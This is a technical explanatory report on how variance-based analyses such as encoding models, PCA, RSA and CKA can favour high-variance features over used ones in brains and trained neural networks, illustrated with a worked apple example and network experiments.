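# Whether regression, encoding models and representational similarity analysis find only part of what a neural system encodes

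## What it means for a system to encode something, and how researchers test for it

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers study brains and artificial neural networks in much the same way. They present inputs, record the internal activity each one produces, and relate that activity to properties of the input, the system's behaviour or another system's activity. Their usual tools include regression, encoding and decoding models, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and principal components analysis (PCA). *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these analyses favour whatever accounts for most of the activity, and so may reveal only part of what a system computes. Judging that claim requires knowing what it means for activity to encode something and what the tools measure.

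### A table of activity

Suppose a researcher shows a monkey four apples, records from three neurons in its brain, and notes which apples it eats. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use a similar toy example, with ripeness as the property of interest. With invented firing rates, in spikes per second, the results might look like this:

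| Apple | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, ripe | 42 | 8 | 11 |
| Red, unripe | 41 | 9 | 7 |
| Green, ripe | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| Green, unripe | 13 | 30 | 7 |

Each row holds the whole group of neurons' responses to one apple, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the apples. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte call the row an activity pattern and the column an activity profile. Many researchers mean the row when they speak of the apple's "representation" in that part of the brain.

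Real tables are much larger but are laid out the same way. The columns may be neurons, electrodes or voxels, which are blocks of tissue a couple of millimetres across in which a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner measures blood oxygenation. One scan can cover hundreds of thousands of voxels. In an artificial network, the columns are the units of one layer, each of which computes a number from the outputs of the layer before. Researchers can read every one of these units exactly, which is not possible when recording from a brain. A feature is any property that can be written as a function of the input, such as the apple's colour, its ripeness or, for an input made of zeros and ones, whether two particular bits differ.

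### Encoded, decodable, used

Activity encodes a feature if it carries information about it, meaning that knowing the activity reduces uncertainty about the feature. This condition is easy to meet: the retina encodes every visible sign of an apple's ripeness, because everything a viewer sees of the apple passes through it. Pohl and colleagues note that, according to information theory, information about a feature can stay the same or fall along a causal chain but never rise. No later stage of the visual system can therefore carry more information about a visible feature than the retina does, so encoding alone explains very little about sight.

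A feature is decodable by a given kind of readout if that readout can recover it from neural activity. Most neuroscientists use a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the activity and compares it with a threshold, because a single downstream neuron could plausibly do the same. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of cats and dogs. A linear readout of retinal activity should be able to distinguish a particular photograph of a cat from a particular photograph of a dog, since the two images produce different patterns. It should fail on new cats and new dogs, because the retinal patterns for the two categories are too intermixed for a weighted sum to separate. Several further stages of nonlinear processing make them separable.

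A system uses a feature if its behaviour depends on the activity that carries the feature. In the apple example, ripeness can be encoded without being linearly decodable, and it can be decodable without being used. The monkey's retina encodes ripeness, but a linear readout of the retina would probably do badly across different varieties and different light. Suppose neuron 3 sits in a later region, where a threshold of 9 spikes per second sorts the ripe apples from the unripe ones. Ripeness is decodable there, but this doesn't establish whether the monkey uses neuron 3. Pohl and colleagues imagine a brain area that receives spill-over activity from the region that guides the choice. Ripeness could be just as decodable from the spill-over area, and activity there would even predict which apples the monkey eats, yet silencing the area would not change the monkey's choices.

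Decoding can also mislead when two features vary together. If the researcher had shown only ripe red apples and unripe green ones, neuron 1 would have looked like a ripeness neuron too. The researcher would need to show a ripe green apple to find that neuron 1 follows colour.

These gaps have appeared in real experiments. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe an fMRI experiment by Williams and colleagues in which people had to discriminate shapes. A decoder could recover the shape category from early visual cortex and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later region. The later region was the only one where decoding worked on correct trials and failed on errors, which suggests that people's answers drew on the information there. A decoder's failure is also weak evidence that information is absent. Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from fMRI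 of certain face-sensitive patches in macaques, although recordings from single neurons in those patches show that the neurons carry it strongly.

All three claims hold for area MT, a region of visual cortex. Neurons there respond preferentially to particular directions of motion, so an observer can predict the direction from their firing. When Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that prefer one direction, the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction, and chemical lesions of MT in monkeys impair motion perception. Yet Ritchie and colleagues report that when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion direction from fMRI, accuracy was 86% in the primary visual cortex and only 65% in the human counterpart of MT. Ranking the two by decoding accuracy would put the region specialised for motion second, although Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the gap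 because the regions differ in functional architecture.

### When activity counts as a representation

Researchers use the word "representation" for more than one of these claims. The group essay *What are we talking about?* describes a range of usage from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to an offline model of the world. In the slides for a workshop talk, the philosopher Rosa Cao distinguishes activity that scientists pick out because it covaries with some variable from signals that play a particular functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Cao (2022) lists two further senses in *What are representations for?*. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), she accepted that researchers could keep using the word for things that have little to do with mental representations, but objected to equivocating between the senses and then claiming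 an explanation. Edouard Machery answered that neuroscientists do keep the two apart.

One could also describe the brain purely as a dynamical system, without saying that it encodes anything. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, accept that such a description should in principle account for everything the brain does. They compare it to describing a computer by its charges and currents, which is possible, but the computer's behaviour is far easier to understand if we interpret those currents as data and instructions.

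Lampinen and colleagues take a pragmatic view, citing Cao's work and also *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022). They count a pattern of activity as a representation insofar as researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. If a pattern represents a stimulus, reactivating it should produce the response to that stimulus even when the stimulus is absent. The stimulation experiments in MT come close to this.

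The causal half is there because correlations are easy to find. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) argue in an earlier preprint, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, that neural activity is sure to correspond statistically to many things it does not represent. For example, many animals flee from a dark shape that grows in their field of view. The activity that causes the flight corresponds to a looming pattern of light, but fleeing is worthwhile because it helps the animal avoid danger.

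Under the preprint's definition, a representation needs more than decodability and causal effect. It must also hold its causal role exclusively, so if either of two parallel populations could drive the behaviour, neither is *the* representation. And it must serve a purpose, because otherwise nobody could say when it misrepresents. The 2022 paper describes three aspects of representation, correlational, causal and teleological. Penn Today, the university's news outlet, illustrates them with a mouse whose neurons fire when it sees a predator, make it run, and are there to help it survive. These further conditions are hard to check (exclusivity requires a comprehensive view of the animal's nervous system), and the argument about variance does not depend on them. For that argument, "representation" can mean just the activity pattern, and "used" can express the causal claim.

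### Four ways of analysing the table

An encoding model predicts neural activity from features. The researcher describes each apple by a list of features, or by the activations of an artificial network that receives the same picture, and fits weights, usually by linear regression, that turn the description into a predicted response for each neuron. The researcher then scores the model on apples left out of the fitting, commonly by the share of the variance in activity that its predictions account for.

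A decoding model works in the opposite direction. It predicts a feature, such as "ripe", from one row of the table, and its score is how often it is correct on rows that were not used to fit it. When the system is an artificial network, researchers call the decoding model a probe.

In RSA, the researcher computes how much each pair of rows differs and records the differences in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with an entry for every pair of apples. A second RDM comes from another brain, a network layer or a hypothesis about which apples should look alike, and the output is the correlation between the two. Because the entries of an RDM correspond to pairs of stimuli rather than to individual neurons, researchers can compare a monkey with a network even though the two have no units in common.

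PCA uses only the table, without features or a second system. It returns a new set of axes, each a weighted mixture of the neurons, ordered from most variance to least. Researchers often look at the first few axes and ignore the rest.

### The assumption, and the question it raises

In encoding models, RSA and PCA, a feature that strongly affects the activity also strongly affects the result. Researchers who use the result to judge what matters in the system must assume that the variance a signal explains in the activity is a good proxy for the signal's importance. Lampinen and colleagues call this a linking assumption.

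The apple example shows how that could go wrong. Pooled over the three neurons, colour accounts for about 99% of the variance in the table and ripeness for about 1%. The first axis from PCA would therefore be colour. The RDM would place the two red apples close together and the two green ones close together, and an encoding model given only the colours would score almost perfectly. Yet the monkey may be choosing by ripeness alone. A decoder would find ripeness immediately, but only if a researcher thought to test for it.

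Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of the uncertainty about a feature that the activity removes, and specificity as the share of the variability in the activity that the feature explains. Decoding accuracy approximates sensitivity, while an encoding model's variance explained approximates specificity. Both measures divide the same shared information by different totals, so either can be high while the other is low. In the table, the activity removes all uncertainty about ripeness, but ripeness explains almost none of the variability in the activity.

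There are decent reasons to assume that larger signals matter more. Brain recordings are noisy, and ordinary variation between trials may hide a difference of four spikes per second from a downstream neuron as well as from the researcher. Weighting all signals equally would be no better, because many components of a network's activity are noise, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. They describe a small network with two outputs, in which all but two dimensions of the activity just before the output must be irrelevant to behaviour. But the same network produced two features of its inputs without error, even though one had about ten times the variance of the other in the network's activity.

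The assumption connects two different kinds of fact. David Marr distinguished what an information-processing system computes from how it does so, and divided the "how" into the algorithm and the physical machinery that carries it out. "Eat it if it is ripe" describes what the monkey computes. The firing rates are part of how it does so, and a second monkey could follow the same rule with a ripeness signal ten times as large, or with one spread thinly over a hundred neurons. Inferring importance from variance means inferring a signal's role in the computation from its size in one particular implementation.

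Whether the methods find "only part" of what a system encodes therefore depends on what counts as the whole. If the whole is all the information present in the activity, the methods do find only part, but this hardly matters. A full list for the retina would contain every visible fact about the scene, most of which the animal never acts on. If the whole is the set of features the system uses, an omission is serious, since an account of the monkey that left out ripeness could not explain what it eats. The question in this report is whether, among the features on which behaviour depends, researchers using these methods systematically recover some and miss others. Lampinen and colleagues think this may happen, but they allow that the recovered features can be real and causally important, so the risk is more that researchers' understanding will be incomplete than that they will have none.

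Even then, "part" is not quite the right word, because if the monkey ignores colour, the analysis has ranked first a feature the monkey does not use. An analysis can therefore miss features the system uses or give prominence to features it does not. Checking for either error requires a list of the used features that does not come from the analysis being tested. Nobody has such a list for a monkey, but for an artificial network, researchers can fix much of it in advance by choosing what to train the network to do.

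## How regression, principal components and similarity matrices weight features

With only two neurons and two features, it is possible to work out by hand how much weight each method gives to each feature. Suppose the researcher shows the monkey many apples, with equal numbers of the four combinations of colour and ripeness, so that an apple's colour is no guide to its ripeness. Let c be +1 for a red apple and −1 for a green one, and let r be +1 for a ripe apple and −1 for an unripe one. After subtracting each neuron's average rate, the researcher finds that neuron 1 responds with 3c and neuron 2 with r. The activity pattern for an apple is

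x = (3c, r)

so the two features lie on perpendicular axes with amplitudes 3 and 1. To begin with, there is no noise.

### Regression from a feature onto activity

For an encoding model with a single feature as its predictor, the share of the variance explained is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − W fᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the pattern for apple i, fᵢ is the value of the feature, W holds one weight per neuron, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over neurons. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) use this quantity to measure how strongly a network represents a feature.

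Every pattern in the example has a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10. The best prediction from colour is (3c, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1, so colour explains 90% of the variance. The best prediction from ripeness is (0, r), which leaves a squared error of 9, so ripeness explains 10%.

The two shares add up to the whole because the features are independent. If most of the red apples were ripe, ripeness's share would have no single correct value. Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025), in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram*, show that correlated predictors can together explain less than, as much as, or more than the sum of what each explains alone. In one of their examples, the first predictor alone explains half the variance and the second alone explains none, but together they explain all of it, because the second cancels the part of the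 first that is unrelated to the response.

The result also depends on pooling the errors over neurons. If the researcher computed R² for each neuron and averaged, colour and ripeness would get 50% each, since one neuron responds only to colour and the other only to ripeness. If the neurons instead mixed the features, with neuron 1 responding with (3c + r)/√2 and neuron 2 with (3c − r)/√2, colour would explain 90% of the variance in each neuron and ripeness 10%, so the averages would also be 90% and 10%. The pooled figures are 90% and 10% in both cases, because this mixing rotates the patterns without changing their lengths.

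### Principal components

PCA starts from the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activity along v. For the unmixed neurons, C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first component is colour, with 90% of the variance, and the second is ripeness. For the mixed neurons, each variance is 5 and the covariance is 4, but the eigenvalues are still 9 and 1. PCA therefore finds the colour and ripeness axes in both cases.

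PCA can find the two features' axes here only because the features are independent, lie on perpendicular axes and have different amplitudes. If both had amplitude 3, every direction would have the same variance and PCA would return an arbitrary pair of axes.

The order of the components matters most when researchers drop some of them. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte mention an encoding analysis by Leo and colleagues, who described 20 hand movements with five principal components because those five explained 90% of the variance in the movement data. Applying the same 90% threshold to the two neurons would keep only the first component and discard all information about ripeness.

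### Distances and their correlation

A common choice for the entries of an RDM is the squared Euclidean distance,

dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

which some researchers also divide by the number of neurons. Two apples of different colours differ by 6 on the first axis and so by 36 once squared. Two apples of different ripeness differ by 2 on the second axis, or 4 once squared. The researcher can compare these distances with an RDM built from colour alone and another built from ripeness alone.

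| Pair of apples | Distance in the neurons | Colour RDM | Ripeness RDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, same ripeness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only ripeness differs | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Only colour differs | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Both differ | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The formula for the correlation between two RDMs, D and E, sums over all pairs of stimuli:

corr(D, E) = Σ (d − d̄)(e − ē) / √[ Σ (d − d̄)² · Σ (e − ē)² ]

With many apples, each row of the table accounts for about a quarter of the pairs. Colour then contributes 36²/4 = 324 to the variance of the distances and ripeness contributes 4²/4 = 4, for a total of 328. The neural RDM therefore has a correlation of √(324/328) = 0.99 with the colour RDM and √(4/328) = 0.11 with the ripeness RDM. Ripeness accounts for 10% of the variance in the activity but only 1.2% of the variance of the distances.

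The drop occurs because the amplitude ratio is squared twice. Colour has three times the amplitude of ripeness, so it contributes nine times as much to the squared distances and 81 times as much to their variance.

These figures depend on the distance measure, the type of correlation and the number of stimuli. With ordinary distances instead of squared ones, the correlation with the ripeness RDM would be 0.22. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, would give 0.45, because in this noise-free case a difference in ripeness always moves a pair up one step in the order. With four apples, one of each kind, there are six pairs, and the colour and ripeness RDMs correlate −0.5 with each other. The neural RDM would then correlate −0.41 with the ripeness RDM, even though a neuron tracks ripeness exactly.

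Machine-learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA that compares two systems by the dot products between their patterns instead of the distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) writes linear CKA in terms of principal components. The score measures how much each component of one system overlaps with each component of the other, and weights each overlap by the product of the two eigenvalues. The two neurons score 9/√(9² + 1²) = 0.99 against a network that represents only colour, and 1/√82 = 0.11 against one that represents only ripeness. These values match the RDM correlations, as expected, because RSA with an extra centring step is equivalent to CKA, a result cited in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025).

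A feature's weight depends on how many neurons carry it as well as on its amplitude in each one. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicating units changes the weights in CKA just as scaling them does. If the monkey had nine identical copies of neuron 2, ripeness would explain as much variance as colour and contribute as much to the distances, even though the copies add no information.

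### Why the direction of prediction matters

A linear decoder predicts a feature as a weighted sum of the activity, f̂ = vᵀx. Dividing neuron 1's activity by 3 gives colour, and neuron 2's activity equals ripeness. In the mixed population, subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's and dividing by √2 cancels colour and leaves ripeness. The decoder recovers both features without error.

Encoding models and decoders both use regression, but their errors are in different units. An encoding model's errors are in activity, so leaving out ripeness adds 1 to the squared error and leaving out colour adds 9. A decoder's errors are in the feature, and both features run from −1 to +1. The decoder can put a large weight on a small signal. If neuron 2's response tripled, ripeness's share of the variance would rise from 10% to 50%, but decoding would stay perfect.

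Kornblith and colleagues state that R² does not change under any invertible linear transformation of the predictors, but does change if one stretches the data being predicted. This also holds when a researcher predicts brain activity from an artificial network. Without noise or a penalty on the weights, a network with both features would explain all the activity of the two neurons, whatever the features' amplitudes in the network. A network with colour alone would explain 90%, and one with ripeness alone 10%.

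Noise makes the decoder less accurate for ripeness than for colour. Suppose each neuron's response varies from trial to trial, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and the decoder calls an apple ripe whenever neuron 2's response is above zero. A ripe apple gives an average response of 1, so the decoder is wrong only when noise lowers the response by more than one standard deviation, and it is right 84% of the time. For colour the margin is three standard deviations, and accuracy is 99.9%. Halving the noise would raise accuracy for ripeness to 98%, while tripling it would lower accuracy to 84% for colour and 63% for ripeness.

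The best argument for taking variance seriously comes from Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, who show that if the noise is Gaussian and equal in every direction, the squared size of a feature's signal, relative to the noise, determines how well the best linear decoder can recover it. In the example, that ratio is nine times higher for colour, the same as the ratio of the variances. But accuracy levels off as the noise shrinks, and once both features are readable on nearly every trial, a ninefold advantage makes no practical difference. So a researcher can infer little about how usable a signal is from its variance without also knowing the noise. An artificial network that always gives the same response to the same input may have no such noise.

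### How ridge penalties bring the weighting back

Real datasets often have more neurons than stimuli, and ordinary regression then has no unique solution. Researchers commonly use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It minimises the average squared error plus α‖v‖², where α sets the strength of the penalty. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the explicit solution, which in terms of averages over stimuli is

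v = (C + αI)⁻¹ · (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ fᵢ

where I is the identity matrix. Along each principal component, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary prediction by

λ / (λ + α)

With eigenvalues of 9 and 1 and α = 3, the factor is 9/12 = 0.75 for colour and 1/4 = 0.25 for ripeness. Recovering a small signal requires a large weight, and the penalty discourages large weights.

How much this matters depends on how the decoder is scored. The ridge decoder predicts 0.25 for a ripe apple and −0.25 for an unripe one, so it still classifies every apple correctly. But its R² is 0.94 for colour and only 0.44 for ripeness. The bias is clearer when the target depends on both features. If the monkey's eagerness for an apple were c + r, the decoder would predict 0.75c + 0.25r, and a researcher who relied on those weights would conclude that colour mattered three times as much as ripeness.

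In an encoding model, the penalty applies to the predictors, so a feature's variance can count twice, once in the predictors and once in the brain responses. Suppose a network has the same amplitudes as the brain, 3 for colour and 1 for ripeness, and the researcher predicts the brain from it with α = 3. Ripeness then explains 4.4% of the variance in the brain responses, down from 10% without the penalty, while colour drops only from 90% to 84%.

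Dropping components before the regression is a harsher form of this shrinkage. It multiplies each component by 1 or 0, and if the researcher keeps only the first, a decoder for ripeness performs at chance. *Double Descent* (2024) points out that ridge regression comes close to this when every eigenvalue is either much larger or much smaller than the penalty. Researchers often choose α by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data, as *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes. The weight on a weak feature therefore depends partly on how noisy the recording was.

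Besides being convenient, the penalty weights features by variance, which is an advantage for a researcher who wants to know how strongly a brain region represents each feature. Without a penalty, an encoding model tests only whether some combination of its features fits the activity. Two models whose features span the same space therefore make identical predictions, even if one has strong colour and weak ripeness and the other the reverse. A ridge penalty is equivalent to a prior expectation about how strongly each feature should appear, and Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte treat that expectation as part of the hypothesis. They simulated three fMRI experiments, two on finger movements and one on images, and measured how often the analysis identified the model that had generated the data. Without a penalty, accuracy was highest with two, three and five components respectively, and fell to chance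 when the models had as many components as the data could distinguish. With the penalty, accuracy improved as they included more components.

### Whitening and what it costs

The most direct way to remove the weighting is to whiten the activity, dividing each principal component by its standard deviation:

x′ = C^(−1/2) x

In the noise-free example, this turns (3c, r) into (c, r), so each feature explains half the variance and the RDM correlates 0.71 with each feature's RDM.

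However, whitening amplifies small amounts of noise as well as small signals. If each neuron has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total variance of the original activity is 12, of which colour makes up 75%, ripeness 8% and noise 17%. The variances along the two axes are now 10 and 2, and whitening sets both to 1. Colour's share of the variance falls to 45% and ripeness's rises to 25%, but noise also rises, to 30%. A larger recording may have hundreds of directions that contain almost only noise, and whitening would give each of them as much weight as colour.

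Estimates along weak directions are also less reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression* (2022) gives the variance of a regression weight along a principal axis as σ²/λ, where σ² is the noise variance and λ the eigenvalue, so the variance is nine times as large for the ripeness axis as for the colour axis. With few neurons, the researcher may not find the right axis. Kang and colleagues analyse a case in which one direction has a larger eigenvalue than all the others. If that eigenvalue exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of stimuli to neurons, the researcher can recover the direction approximately from the recorded sample. Below the threshold, the estimated direction is almost unrelated to the true one, and rescaling it would not help.

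Mahalanobis distance builds a similar correction into the RDM:

dᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The weighting of features depends on the choice of Σ. If Σ is the covariance of the activity across stimuli, the distance is the same as the Euclidean distance after whitening, and colour and ripeness count equally. In RSA, however, Σ is usually the covariance of the noise. Here the noise is the same in both neurons, so a difference in colour still counts 36 and a difference in ripeness 4. If the noise in neuron 1 had a standard deviation of 3, the colour distance would also be 4. A distance based on the noise covariance measures how easily a reader could tell two apples apart and is not meant to weight features equally.

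Noise also inflates distances, because squaring makes every random difference positive. With noise of standard deviation 1 in both neurons, two apples of the same colour and ripeness would have an expected squared distance of 4, the same amount that a real difference in ripeness contributes. The crossnobis estimator avoids this by measuring the difference between two patterns in separate parts of the data and multiplying the results, so that independent noise averages out to zero. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, recommend it for most fMRI data. They also describe a separate procedure, whitening the entries of the RDM, which corrects for the related errors of distances that share a stimulus and makes the scores of competing models less variable.

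Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two systems by finding a weighted sum of units in each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finding further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Its score is the average of the squared correlations, so each pair counts equally. Under CCA, a network that encodes only colour and a network that encodes only ripeness would both match the two neurons perfectly, whereas their CKA scores were 0.99 and 0.11.

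Kornblith and colleagues show a drawback of this equal treatment. Any measure that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same score to every representation whose patterns are linearly independent. Patterns can be linearly independent whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli. Singular vector CCA, a common fix, first keeps only the leading components that explain a chosen share of the variance. With a cut-off of 99%, ripeness would be kept at an amplitude of 1 but lost at 0.3, so the fix partly restores the weighting by variance.

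They also trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design from different random starting weights, and tested whether each measure could match a layer in one network with the same layer in another. Linear CKA succeeded 99% of the time, linear regression 45%, and the better of two versions of CCA 11%. In a second test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, every measure did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best. Matching a layer is also much easier than finding all the features it computes, and may require only the large components. But the first result does show that networks trained separately arrived at similar large components.

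## Why trained networks give some features more variance than others

The apple example doesn't explain why colour has three times the amplitude of ripeness. In an artificial network, training determines the amplitudes, so researchers can test what influences them. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of each input at once, with a separate output for each feature. The features were statistically independent in the data. Each feature therefore had the same role in the network's behaviour, determining one output, so any difference in variance between features must have another cause.

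### An easy feature and a hard one

The simplest of these networks is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which every unit takes a weighted sum of the layer below and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. It has four hidden layers, with 64 units in the last. The input is a list of 32 zeros and ones (the paper's appendix gives 64), and the network reports two features of it:

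easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of one input bit. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining bits are noise. In the main runs, the researchers copied the easy bit onto four inputs so that both features would depend on four inputs. In a check with a single copy, the gap was slightly smaller but the pattern was the same.

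The second feature is hard because flipping any one of the four bits changes the answer. No group of three or fewer bits carries any information about it, so the network has to build it up in stages. It must finish by the last hidden layer, because each output is only a linear readout of that layer's 64 units. The outputs don't require either feature to have more variance than the other.

After training on 4,096 examples, the network outputs both features perfectly for new inputs. Yet Lampinen and colleagues report in their 2025 article that, in the last hidden layer, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only around 5%. The amplitude ratio is therefore roughly 3 to 1, much as in the apple example. Neither feature explains the remaining variance, which is a little under half of the total.

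The network learns the easy feature almost at once. Even before training, a linear readout of the last hidden layer can recover it with at least 98% accuracy. The hard feature takes far longer to learn. The easy feature's variance, relative to the total variance at the end of training, keeps growing long after the network has learned to output that feature correctly, especially while accuracy on the hard feature is improving fastest.

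Measurements of individual units in one network suggest how this happens. The units that end up with the most variance due to the hard feature began with the most variance due to the easy one. Their easy signal also grows as they acquire the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues describe a cooperative pressure that inflates the easy feature. One plausible mechanism is that training makes such a unit respond more strongly, which amplifies the hard signal and everything else the unit carries.

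### Learning order

The easy feature might dominate because it is easy, or only because the network learns it first. To find out, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in variance, but the easy feature still overtook the hard one soon after its training began and stayed ahead. Training the easy feature first made little difference, since the network learns it first anyway.

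A network's training history affects its activity. Two networks can output the same two features equally accurately and still differ in how much each feature contributes to the variance of their activity, because they learned the features in different orders. Their performance on ordinary test inputs would not reveal this difference.

Earlier experiments also suggest that networks favour features that are easier to decode before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Before training, a linear decoder could read colour best from the upper layers, then shape, then texture. When two of these properties predicted the label equally well, the one that had been easier to decode before training was much easier to decode afterwards. The other sometimes became harder to decode than it had been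 at the start. In a separate task with binary inputs, an easy feature could suppress a hard one that predicted the label better. But the features in those experiments predicted the same label, so a network could do well with only one of them. In the 2024 experiments the network needs both features, and the easy one still dominates.

### Two ways to compute XOR

The other cause lies in the steps by which a network computes a nonlinear feature. The smallest example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Lampinen and colleagues describe two ways to build it from simpler operations. Two bits differ if at least one of them is 1 and they are not both 1. They also differ if the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. A network could use either method, with one unit for each half:

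| X | Y | XOR | Method 1: X or Y | Method 1: not both | Method 2: X, not Y | Method 2: Y, not X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout recovers XOR from both pairs of units. With method 1 it adds the two units and subtracts 1, and with method 2 it adds them. But the methods discard different information. The units of method 1 respond identically to 01 and 10, so a later layer could not recover which bit was 1. The units of method 2 distinguish those inputs but respond identically to 00 and 11. Therefore no transformation, linear or nonlinear, can compute either pair's activity from the other's. If an RDM were built for each pair from the squared distances between its responses to the four inputs, the two RDMs would correlate at −1, although both pairs compute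 the same function.

XOR also explains little of the variance in units that only help compute it. If the four inputs are equally common, each unit in the table has a variance of 3/16. Knowing XOR shifts the best prediction for a unit by 1/4 from its average, up or down, which accounts for a variance of 1/16. XOR therefore explains one third of the variance under either method, and the intermediate steps account for the rest. By contrast, a linear feature copied onto two units would explain all of their variance.

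The four-bit feature offers more scope for this. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a natural first step in computing it is to count how many of the four bits are 1. A network might depend entirely on a unit that held this count, yet the feature would explain none of that unit's variance, because the average count is 2 whether the number of ones is odd or even.

### Counting every input pattern

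To include the intermediate steps, the regression used a different predictor. Four bits can form 16 patterns, so 16 numbers described each input, with a 1 for the pattern it contained and 0 for the rest. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the regression can capture every intermediate step that depends only on those bits, however nonlinear. In the XOR example, this would raise the variance explained from one third to all of it. The easy feature doesn't need this change because a single bit has only two patterns, and its value already distinguishes them.

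This broader regression still showed a large gap in favour of the easy feature when the network learned both features together. The gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly ahead.

It makes sense that neither change is enough alone. When a network learns both features together, the easy feature gains more variance early on, and the hard feature's intermediate steps don't make up the difference, even when the regression counts all of them. Training the hard feature first gives those steps more variance than the easy feature, but a regression on the final answer detects only part of what they gain.

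The broader regression may somewhat overestimate how much variance the hard feature explains. Even in an untrained network, the 16 patterns explain more variance than the easy feature does, presumably because random weights pass on traces of every input. Some of the variance attributed to the hard feature may therefore be left over from before training and never used by the network. The regression can also underestimate the hard feature's variance by missing activity that mixes the four bits with the noise bits. Running it also requires knowing which four inputs matter, and researchers know this about the network because it was designed that way, but they hardly ever know it about a brain.

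### Frequency, position and the number of possible answers

How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, where one feature of each kind had the value 1 in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks output all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty. The researchers suggest that a common feature effectively receives more updates during training, so the network learns it earlier. Part of the difference also arises because a rare feature itself varies less. A feature that equals 1 half the time has a variance of 0.25, and one that equals 1 a tenth of the time has a variance of 0.09. Even if both changed the activity by the same amount when they switched from 0 to 1, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance.

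Features also affect each other's variance. In networks trained on four features of mixed difficulty, adding easy features tended to reduce the variance of harder ones, and adding features of the hardest kind tended to increase the variance of simpler ones.

The researchers then studied transformers with two parts, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the answers one after another. In one task the input was a string of letters, and the answers were about separate chunks of it, such as whether a chunk exactly matched a target or whether an odd number of its letters matched. Just before the decoder gave each answer, simple features explained more of its variance than complex ones, and features reported in earlier answers generally explained more than later ones. In the encoder, by contrast, no feature explained much of the variance, and features that involved more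 letters tended to explain more.

The feature that explains the most variance can be simple at one stage of a network and structural at another. For strings of nested brackets, the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance in the encoder, while the type of the first bracket, which requires no knowledge of the nesting, explained the most in the decoder.

A third task used English sentences from a small artificial grammar. In the decoder, a noun's identity explained far more variance than its number (singular or plural), and a sentence's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) explained more than its tense (past or present). In both comparisons, the feature that explained more variance has more possible values. Lampinen and colleagues consider this reasonable in retrospect, since each value has its own output and the last layer has to distinguish them. But a researcher who ranked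 features by variance would partly be ranking them by how many values they can take.

### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

Image networks provide the clearest exception. The researchers trained two kinds of convolutional network to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. Both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In the plain kind, colour dominated the variance at the final pooling layer, as expected. In ResNets, which also have residual connections that add a layer's input to its output, shape dominated instead, and colour led only briefly at the start of training.

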